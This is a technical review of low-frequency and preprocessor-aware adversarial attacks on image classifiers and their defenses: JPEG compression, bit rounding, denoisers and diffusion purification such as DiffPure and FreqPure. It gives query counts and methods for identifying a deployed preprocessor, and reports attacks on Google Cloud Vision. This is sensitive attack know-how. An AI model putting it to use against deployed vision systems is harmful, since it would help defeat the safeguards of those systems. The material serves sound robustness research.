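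The defenses still force the low-frequency attack to use many more queries. Without a defense, half of the successful runs reached an error of 0.001 within 1,128 queries. With one, the average error took 30,000 queries to fall to that level, and both versions of the attack fail on one of the example images that Guo and colleagues show. They did not test NES against the defenses.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service with unknown preprocessing. On a photograph of a dog, the low-frequency attack replaced the top label after about 1,000 queries with a fairly unobtrusive perturbation, while the pixel version had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. Brunner and colleagues made the service label a person as a bear after 346 queries. Each result comes from a single image, so they show only that such attacks can work on a deployed system.

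### A worked example of JPEG rounding

After applying the DCT to each 8×8 block, JPEG divides every coefficient V by a step size Q, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by Q again:

$$V' = Q\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{V}{Q}\right)$$

A change to a coefficient V has no effect unless it moves V/Q, where Q is the step size, past a rounding threshold. The example below uses a grayscale image with values from 0 to 255. The step sizes and clean coefficients are invented, with a small step for the flat wave (the block's average brightness) and a large step for the fastest wave.

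A mean squared error of 0.001 lets the attacker change a typical pixel by about 8 out of 255. Random pixel noise of this size changes each of the block's 64 coefficients by about 8. A smooth perturbation that brightens the whole block by 8 has the same mean squared error, but it changes only the flat wave's coefficient, by 64.

| | Flat wave (Q = 8) | Fastest wave (Q = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean coefficient | 403 | 3 |
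| After JPEG | 400 | 0 |
| With pixel noise | 411 | 11 |
| After JPEG | 408 | 0 |
| With smooth perturbation | 467 | 3 |
| After JPEG | 464 | 0 |

JPEG completely removes the pixel noise from the highest-frequency wave. The noise would survive there only if it pushed the coefficient above 25 or below −25, about three times its typical size. The smooth perturbation passes through intact because the flat coefficient still differs from its clean value by 64 after rounding. The subspace with r = 1/8 is particularly well suited to attacking this defense. In a 224-pixel image, it has exactly one dimension per color channel for each 8×8 block, and its highest-frequency wave repeats about every two blocks, so the perturbation is close to flat within a block.

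JPEG erases the individual steps of an attack even more easily than the finished perturbation. If each step has a fifth of the perturbation's length, pixel noise changes each coefficient by only 1.6, while smooth noise can change the flat coefficient by about 13, which is more than a full quantization step. When JPEG erases the noise, the model returns the same label as before, so the boundary attack accepts the step and the attacker learns nothing about whether the direction was good.

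Rounding to 3 bits is not a filter in the usual sense. The levels are about 36 apart, so a change of 1.6 makes roughly 4% of the pixel values jump by 36, whether the change is smooth or not. Smooth noise makes neighboring values jump in the same direction, which can add up to a visible patch, while pixel noise makes them jump up or down at random. This may be why smooth noise did better. The pixel attack stalled here too, which suggests that something other than frequency was also limiting it.

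### Frequency or ignorance of the preprocessor?

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, offer a different explanation. A preprocessor maps many slightly different images to the same output, so an attacker who ignores this wastes queries on differences that never reach the classifier. On this view, the pixel attack fails because it ignores the preprocessor, and accounting for it should restore the attack's performance even with pixel noise.

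Their preprocessor-aware attack modifies label-only attacks that estimate a gradient. The attacker runs each noisy image x + αu through their own copy of the preprocessor t, submits the result and works out which change survived:

$$u'_b=\frac{t(x+\alpha u_b)-t(x)}{\lVert t(x+\alpha u_b)-t(x)\rVert_2},\qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u'_b$$

Here φ is +1 if the model's label is one the attacker wants and −1 if it isn't, and B is the number of noisy images. An ordinary attack multiplies φ by the original noise u, including the parts that the preprocessor erased, while a preprocessor-aware attack multiplies it by u′, the change that survives preprocessing. The aware attack then passes the estimated gradient back through a differentiable approximation of the preprocessor to find how to change the original image.

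Sitawarin and colleagues tested attacks with and without this change, and with and without smooth noise, on an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 5,000 queries per image. The base attack was QEBA by Li and colleagues, in the version that draws noise on a small grid and enlarges it to the image size, rather than the version that uses the DCT. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation for targeted attacks, so smaller numbers mean a stronger attack. The smooth-noise results use the best grid size.

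| Preprocessor | Noise | Attacker ignores preprocessor | Attacker accounts for preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | Pixel | 64.9 | 28.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | Smooth | 52.7 | 21.0 |
| 4 bits per value | Pixel | 71.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 bits per value | Smooth | 56.4 | 28.8 |

Smooth noise alone shortened the perturbation by about a fifth, and accounting for the preprocessor alone shortened it by more than half. The best combination against JPEG reduced its length to 21.0, close to the 19.1 that the attack reached with no preprocessor. Elsewhere the paper gives 26.1 for that combination, which would still be half the length of the unaware attack's perturbation. The unaware attack's perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and remained longer than the aware attack's.

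Smooth noise also helped less against JPEG than when the only preprocessing step was cropping the image's edges, where it shortened the unaware attacker's perturbation by 35%, from 34.0 to 22.2. Under the filter explanation, smooth noise should help more against JPEG, because cropping does not remove any frequencies.

For JPEG, however, accounting for the preprocessor partly overlaps with keeping to low frequencies. Most of the changes that survive JPEG are low-frequency, so an attacker who accounts for it probably ends up with mostly low-frequency directions even when starting from pixel noise. Accounting for the preprocessor helped almost as much with rounding to 4 bits, which does not select for frequency in this way.

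Step size also matters. HopSkipJump is another label-only attack that estimates gradients from pixel noise. Sitawarin and colleagues ran it untargeted against the same preprocessors, using its default step-size setting and the best of several others.

| Preprocessor | Unaware, default setting | Unaware, best setting | Aware, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.6 | – |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
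| JPEG, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 bits per value | 32.3 | 9.7 | 3.1 |

Guo and colleagues used a mean squared error of 0.001 as their threshold, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 12.3 on images of this size. With the default step-size setting, the pixel attack that was unaware of the preprocessor produced perturbations far longer than this. With a much larger setting (100,000 instead of 10 for JPEG at quality 60), its perturbations were well below the threshold after 5,000 queries, without any frequency restriction. Larger steps probably help because they cross more of the rounding thresholds. The preprocessor-aware attack did even better against JPEG than the original attack did with no preprocessor, perhaps because the network handles compressed images less well.

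In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the low-frequency boundary attack used a large fixed noise size, while the pixel version adjusted its noise during the attack. The two versions therefore differed in step size as well as frequency, and against a preprocessor the step size may explain much of the difference in results. The conclusion that such defenses are "very potent against black-box attacks" holds for the pixel version of the attack but not for label-only attacks in general.

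Sitawarin and colleagues did not run the boundary attack against JPEG, so they did not exactly repeat Guo and colleagues' experiment. They tested JPEG qualities of 60 and 80, on either side of the 75 that Guo and colleagues used, but with different networks and attacks. They also chose the best setting after seeing the results, whereas a real attacker would have to use queries to find it.

### Finding out which preprocessor is in use

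An attacker who wants to account for the preprocessor first has to identify it. Sitawarin and colleagues start by using about 40 queries to find two images that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel value but get different labels. Almost any further change will push at least one of them across the decision boundary. For each candidate preprocessor, they then change both images in a way that this preprocessor would erase. If the labels stay the same over several such trials, that candidate is probably the right one.

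In tests on ImageNet classifiers hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70 queries on average. Identifying an arbitrary resizing step took 632, or about 50 if the attacker considered only common sizes. The attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once to attack any number of images, so these queries are few compared with the thousands each image needs.

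The method works only for preprocessors on the list, and the attack needs a working copy of the preprocessor. A copy is easy to get for JPEG but harder for a denoising network with private weights. Even with a copy, the results on learned preprocessors were mixed. Against SwinIR, a transformer-based denoiser, accounting for the denoiser reduced the average length of HopSkipJump's perturbations from 24.4 to 10.5. An earlier attack from *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, which Sitawarin and colleagues adapted for comparison, averaged 55.0, worse than ignoring the denoiser. Against two neural compression models, targeted QEBA improved only from 78.6 to 75.8 and from 86.9 to 77.9.

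Low-frequency noise needs no list of candidates and no copy of the defense. That may be its main practical advantage, especially against learned denoisers.

### Score-based attacks on the guided denoiser

In their 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks on three defenses: JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and the guided denoiser that won the 2017 competition. Their basic attack drew random probes from either the full pixel space or a 7,500-dimensional subspace. Noise in the subspace is a 50×50 grid of blocks, each about 6 pixels wide with a single value per color channel. The subspace is close to a low-frequency one, though the block edges contain some high frequencies.

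The attacks were untargeted and used 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 budget equal to a mean squared error of 0.001, and a limit of 10,000 queries per attack. The query counts in the table are averages over successful attacks. The last column gives the reduction in total queries per successful image, assuming every failed attack used all 10,000 queries.

| Target | Success, full space | Success, subspace | Queries, full space | Queries, subspace | Saving per success |
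|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, no defense | 97.7% | 99.1% | 1,309 | 910 | 1.5-fold |
| JPEG compression | 41.5% | 70.4% | 3,126 | 2,828 | 2.4-fold |
| Random resizing and padding | 19.5% | 54.9% | 3,259 | 2,819 | 4.0-fold |
| Guided denoiser | 50.3% | 83.7% | 3,569 | 2,230 | 3.2-fold |

Against JPEG, the subspace reduces the average query count by less than 10%. Most of its benefit is a higher success rate, as the calculation predicted for attacks with a query limit. Measured in queries per successful attack, the subspace saves more against every defense than against the undefended model. This fits the filter explanation, although the advantage is largest for random resizing, which does not filter out any frequency. With random resizing, two queries with the same image can return different scores, so a probe's effect has to be large enough to detect despite this randomness. Smooth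 probes probably change the loss more and are less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

The denoiser result extends what Sharma and colleagues found for grey-box and transfer attacks. An attacker who queries the whole defended system can fool it on five out of six images with smooth noise, but on only half with pixel noise.

Cheng and colleagues also guided the probes with the gradient of an undefended ResNet-152. They smoothed the gradient first because smoothed gradients transfer better to defended models. Without the subspace, the guidance raised the success rate against random resizing from 19.5% to 60.4% but made almost no difference against the denoiser. With the subspace, the guided attack succeeded on 81.1% of images against JPEG, 82.3% against random resizing and 89.6% against the denoiser.

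Probe size may explain part of the advantage of smooth noise here too. None of the attacks accounted for the preprocessor, and each probe changed a typical pixel value by only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.03 of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Cheng and colleagues kept the settings from their attacks on undefended models, so larger probes might have helped the full-space attack, as larger steps helped HopSkipJump. For JPEG, smooth noise would probably reduce queries by less than the reported 2.4-fold if the attacker tuned the probe size.

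### Adversarially trained models without a denoiser

Brunner and colleagues also entered their attack in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which followed the 2017 competition and let attackers query the defended models. Each attack could make 1,000 queries per TinyImageNet image. Perturbation size had no fixed limit, and attacks were scored by the median ℓ2 norm of their perturbations over 200 images and the five best defenses. Brunner and colleagues learned from other participants that most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training. Denoisers were absent, so filtering is unlikely to explain an advantage for smooth noise here.

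The first attack used pure guessing. It added random noise of a given length to the image and reduced the length whenever the label changed. In this untargeted test, ordinary noise needed a median length of 11.15 and Perlin noise only 4.28, which on 64×64 images correspond to typical changes of about 26/255 and 10/255 per value. The attack could not follow a gradient or build on earlier queries, so the difference must come from how often smooth patterns fool these models.

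The targeted boundary attack improved less. Perlin noise reduced the median perturbation length from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding gradients from surrogate models, one of them adversarially trained, reduced it to 9.5. This attack won second place in the targeted track, but 9.5 corresponds to a typical change of about 22/255 per value, so 1,000 queries were not enough to bring most targeted perturbations within the usual budgets.

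Smooth noise therefore still helps against ensemble-trained models on TinyImageNet, at least for perturbations of this size. Brunner and colleagues did not run the same attacks on an ordinary TinyImageNet classifier, so we can't tell from their results whether adversarial training increased or reduced the advantage. The results also don't extend to PGD-trained models.

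## Low-frequency attacks on diffusion-based purification

Smooth perturbations passed almost undiminished through the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, possibly because its training set contained only unrestricted perturbations. The denoiser in diffusion purification is trained on ordinary photographs with random noise added, not on attacks. The statistics of photographs are still a reason to expect it to treat smooth and fine-grained perturbations differently.

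### Adding noise and removing it

Nie and colleagues proposed the standard version, DiffPure, in 2022. The defender scales the incoming image x down slightly and adds Gaussian noise η:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

The time t\*, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise, because α falls from 1 toward 0 as t\* rises. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates how to make the noisy image more like the training images, and the process adds a little fresh noise. The finished image goes to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is supposed to drown out the perturbation, and the denoising steps to restore the photograph's content.

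In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) kept the original settings of t\* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. On the usual noise schedule, these settings add noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 and 66/255, which is about five times the common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 (8/255) and sixteen times the one on ImageNet (4/255).

A defender cannot simply add more noise. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under a PGD attack at 4/255. Raising t\*, which sets the amount of noise, from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under attack) from 40.6% to 48.2%. At t\* = 0.4, robust accuracy fell to 41.7%, and accuracy on clean images dropped from 72.9% to 61.7%.

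A related purifier, GDMP, adds a guidance term that pulls the image toward the input during denoising. On CIFAR-10 it uses less noise than DiffPure but repeats the whole process four times.

### Why smooth perturbations should survive

Pei and colleagues compare the strength of the image with that of the noise at each frequency f:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_f=\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\,|X_f|}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,|\eta_f|}$$

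Here X_f and η_f are the weights of the same wave in the image and in the noise. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, while the waves in a photograph get weaker as their frequency rises. The ratio therefore falls with frequency, and the noise hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes.

A simplified model shows what this means for an attacker. Suppose that the weight of each wave varies from photograph to photograph like a Gaussian variable with typical size s_f, independently of the other waves. An ideal denoiser then multiplies each noisy weight by

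$$g_f=\frac{s_f^2}{s_f^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Any perturbation of that wave shrinks by the same factor. The table uses the ImageNet noise level and an invented but plausible 224-pixel photograph, in which s_f is 2,400 divided by the number of cycles across the image. All sizes are on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Wavelength | Typical weight in the photograph | Typical weight in the noise | Share of a perturbation that survives |
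|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 600 | 66 | 99% |
| 14 pixels | 150 | 66 | 84% |
| 7 pixels | 75 | 66 | 56% |
| 3.5 pixels | 38 | 66 | 24% |
| 2 pixels | 21 | 66 | 10% |

A perturbation in the low-frequency subspace with r = 1/8 would keep roughly 80% or more of its strength, while one that alternates from pixel to pixel would lose 90%. Noise disturbs both equally, so the difference comes from the denoiser. It can treat high-frequency patterns as noise because photographs contain so little at those frequencies, but it has to keep low-frequency ones.

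Real diffusion models do not handle each wave separately. For instance, they can restore a sharp edge from its surroundings, so the percentages are only a guide. The per-wave model also gives a prediction for query attacks. The gradient that reaches the attacker shrinks by the same factors, so purification should raise a, the low-frequency share of the gradient, and therefore the saving in queries. The studies below did not count queries, so this prediction remains untested.

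### The DiffBreak attack

Kassis and colleagues adapted their low-frequency attack from UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks from images. The attacker adds a change δ to the pixels and passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters F with weights θ:

$$\min_{\delta,\,\theta}\ \ \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)+c\cdot\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\ 0\big\}$$

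Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Unlike in an ordinary blur, each pixel has its own weights, which the attacker optimizes together with δ. Neighbors of a very different color get less weight, which protects edges. The CIFAR-10 version applies four filters in sequence, each between 3 and 7 pixels wide.

The loss ℓ is lowest when the classifier misclassifies the purified image. The attacker computes the gradient of ℓ through the purifier and the classifier and averages it over many random purifications, so this is an adaptive white-box attack.

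The second term replaces the ℓp budget with a penalty on LPIPS distance, so there is no fixed limit on how far a single pixel value may move. LPIPS measures the distance between two images from the activations of an image-recognition network and is fitted to human judgments of similarity. The penalty is zero up to a distance of 0.05, which Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work as a level that people do not notice, and the attacker discards any result above it.

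This attack is less strictly low-frequency than one that uses a DCT mask, which excludes all high-frequency components. The filters smooth the photograph as well as δ, so the total change can include the loss of fine detail from the photograph.

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure and GDMP on 256 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five classifiers in total. Because purification is random, they strengthened the defense by purifying each image 128 times on CIFAR-10 or 8 times on ImageNet and taking the majority label. Robust accuracy was zero for five of the ten combinations of purifier and classifier. The highest value was 3.1%, or 8 of 256 images, for DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10.

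Using an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did not help. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DiffPure was 0.8%, compared with 2.7% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Kassis and colleagues say only that the network was adversarially trained, so the result cannot be tied to a particular training method or budget.

### Gradients, constraint or frequency?

Several changes separate these figures from the high robust accuracies that earlier papers reported, and only one of them concerns frequency.

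Better gradients, without any use of low frequencies, account for a large part of the drop. Denoising runs a large network many times, and storing every pass takes too much memory, so earlier attackers approximated the gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on these defenses to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness. Kassis and colleagues recompute the passes one at a time to get the exact gradient, and they fixed errors in earlier code that used this method. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 and a single purification, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.6% in the original evaluation and 48.1% with their gradients. GDMP's was 75.6% with an approximate gradient and 19.5% with the exact one.

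Measured robustness also depends on the number of purifications. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that testing only one understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure's robust accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 fell from 35.2% to 17.2%. A majority vote over 128 copies raised robust accuracy to 47.7%.

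The fairest comparison therefore uses exact gradients and the same majority vote for both attacks. The ℓ∞ attack in the table is AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 92.2% | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 92.2% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
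| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 77.0% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 77.3% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 75.0% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

Attacks with exact gradients alone defeat these purifiers on about half or more of the CIFAR-10 images and on most ImageNet images. The low-frequency attack removes the remaining robust accuracy, between 30 and 45 percentage points. Kassis and colleagues explain this by arguing that noise easily masks large changes to individual pixels, while smooth, low-frequency changes affect many pixels and survive most of the random denoising paths. This agrees with the simplified model above.

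But the two attacks also differ in their constraint. A smooth change in color or brightness can move pixel values well beyond 8/255 while the LPIPS distance stays small, and Kassis and colleagues name this larger permitted distortion as an advantage of low frequencies. We therefore cannot tell from the table how much of the effect comes from a smoother perturbation and how much from a bigger one.

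Their test of StAdv, an older attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, suggests that the constraint matters a good deal. StAdv also has no norm budget, and with exact gradients it too defeated every system under majority vote on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 the distortion was hard to notice at such a low resolution, so an attacker did not need the filters. On ImageNet the images were visibly damaged, and gentler settings stopped the attack from working. The filters' clearest advantage is therefore that they can fool the purifier on large photographs without obvious damage.

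Two experiments would separate the causes. The first would run an ℓ∞ attack with exact gradients and a DCT mask, like the one Sharma and colleagues used in 2019, at the same budget as the unrestricted attack (4/255 or 8/255). The second would confine an attack to high frequencies under the LPIPS limit of 0.05. Current evidence shows that smooth attacks with a perceptual limit defeat standard diffusion purifiers, but not that smoothness gives an advantage at an equal ℓ∞ budget.

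### Purifiers that optimize the image

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 and reported two defenses that withstood it. Both replace the usual denoising sequence with an optimization that adjusts the attacked image over a series of steps.

In TARO's basic form, each step adds a small and a large amount of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The heavily noised version gives a coarse estimate u_c, which keeps the overall structure but loses detail. The lightly noised version gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps the detail and possibly some of the attack. The purifier moves the image toward

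$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

With γ above 1, the target goes past the fine estimate and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. AAOpt, an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas, uses one noise level at a time. It adds a second model, trained on adversarial perturbations, to estimate how likely the removed part is to be an attack. TARO-2-AA combines that model with the two noise levels.

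| Purifier | Robust accuracy, attack on the purifier itself | Robust accuracy, attack transferred from DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | – |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% ± 4.4 | 93.2% ± 2.9 |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% ± 1.5 | 94.7% ± 1.4 |

The zeros for standard purification support DiffBreak, because a different group obtained them with a different diffusion model. The high figures need more caution, because Wesego and Rooshenas designed both surviving defenses and ran the test themselves, on 64 images over three trials. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA differ by 9 out of 192 results. Wesego and Rooshenas also averaged gradients over 20 purified copies, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10.

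A larger uncertainty is whether the attack had the right gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas explain that each step of such a purifier already uses a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate through a gradient computation, and common software omits the terms this requires by default. When they included these terms in an attack on CLIPure, another purifier based on optimization, the robust accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. Their main PGD tests use a one-step approximation of the gradient, and in describing the low-frequency test they do not specify which gradient they used.

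A separate AutoAttack test with an ℓ∞ budget did differentiate through the full optimization. On 128 images, AAOpt kept 85.5% accuracy and TARO-2-AA kept 87.5%, which makes it less likely that the defenses rely entirely on broken gradients. The test did not cover low-frequency perturbations, though, and robustness claims in this field have a poor record of holding up. MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had reported 92.7% on CIFAR-10, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% with exact gradients, even under a majority vote.

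Wesego and Rooshenas also give no low-frequency result for TARO without the perturbation model, although they list its settings for that attack. The basic version did much worse against ℓ2 attacks (69.2%) than ℓ∞ attacks (88.3%), which they attribute to smoother, more widely spread distortions. Adding the perturbation model raised the ℓ2 figure to 88.2%. If smooth distortions are the weak point, much of the reported resistance may come from the perturbation model. The defense would then depend again on which attacks its designers trained it on.

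### Attacks on amplitude and phase

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, reported that diffusion purification copes well with frequency-based attacks. The Fourier transform gives every wave in an image an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Their attacks multiply the amplitudes M, shift the phases φ, change the pixels, or combine these:

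$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left((M\odot\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right)+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

On ImageNet, amplitude attacks reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 to 13.0% and a ViT-B-16 to 1.9%. After DiffPure with t\* = 0.15, accuracy on the same images rose to 67.1% and 74.7%. Results for phase attacks were almost identical. Accuracy on purified clean images was 70.1% and 76.0%, so recovery was nearly complete.

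Amerehi and Healy optimized each perturbation against the classifier alone and purified the finished image afterward, so their attacks were not adaptive. In this grey-box setting, even JPEG compression can look effective. Their attacks could also change any frequency, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker changes only low frequencies.

Purification restored ViT-B-16 more completely than ResNet-50, although the perturbations for ViT-B-16 were mostly at middle and low frequencies and those for ResNet-50 were mostly at high ones. This seems to contradict the prediction that low-frequency perturbations survive purification. The size of the perturbations could explain the result. The attack penalizes ℓ2 length, and a classifier that a very small perturbation can fool may recover after a small disturbance, even if much of the perturbation remains. The two networks may also differ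 in how well they handle purified images. A fixed-budget attack on the purifier and classifier together would test the prediction better.

### A purifier that copies low frequencies from the attacked image

Pei and colleagues built a purifier, FreqPure, on the assumption that attacks leave low frequencies largely intact. They compared clean and attacked versions of 512 ImageNet images for five networks, using PGD and AutoAttack with several ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase grew with frequency. PGD and AutoAttack search the whole pixel space, so the finding describes attacks that aren't restricted by frequency. An attack confined to low frequencies would produce the opposite pattern by design.

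Pei and colleagues' measure of damage also favors this result. They divide the change in each amplitude by the clean image's amplitude at that frequency, and clean amplitudes are much smaller at high frequencies. In the invented photograph above, a perturbation that changes every amplitude by 4 alters a 56-pixel wave by 0.7% and a 2-pixel wave by 19%. Even if the perturbation were ten times stronger at 56 pixels, it would alter that wave by only 7%. The same disturbance also shifts the phase of a weak wave much more than that of a strong one. The measurement therefore shows how much of the photograph remains at each frequency, but not which part of the perturbation fools the classifier.

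FreqPure acts on this at every denoising step by replacing the lowest-frequency amplitudes of the current estimate with those of the attacked image and keeping the lowest-frequency phases within a small range of the attacked image's. At the settings that worked best on CIFAR-10, it replaces the amplitudes of 25 of the 1,024 frequencies and constrains the phases of 9. FreqPure therefore copies any change an attacker makes to those 25 amplitudes into the purified image, and neither the noise nor the denoiser removes it.

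This band may be too narrow to do much harm on CIFAR-10, since the ordinary network Yin and colleagues tested was least sensitive to the very lowest frequencies. The remaining frequencies go through ordinary diffusion purification, so they are still vulnerable to the smooth attacks that defeated DiffPure.

Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure only with PGD, AutoAttack and BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. They did not try a low-frequency attack, although such attacks had been public since 2018. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 59.4% under PGD and 77.4% under AutoAttack. Without copying the amplitudes and constraining the phases, accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.7%.

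AutoAttack is usually the stronger of the two, so a higher score against it suggests that the attack was not working properly. Pei and colleagues approximated the gradient using a shortened denoising process and acknowledge that accurate gradients remain difficult to compute. Kassis and colleagues compared this type of approximation with exact gradients on DiffPure and found that it left robust accuracy about 4 points higher under a ten-copy majority vote. FreqPure's real robustness is therefore probably lower than reported, even against unrestricted attacks.
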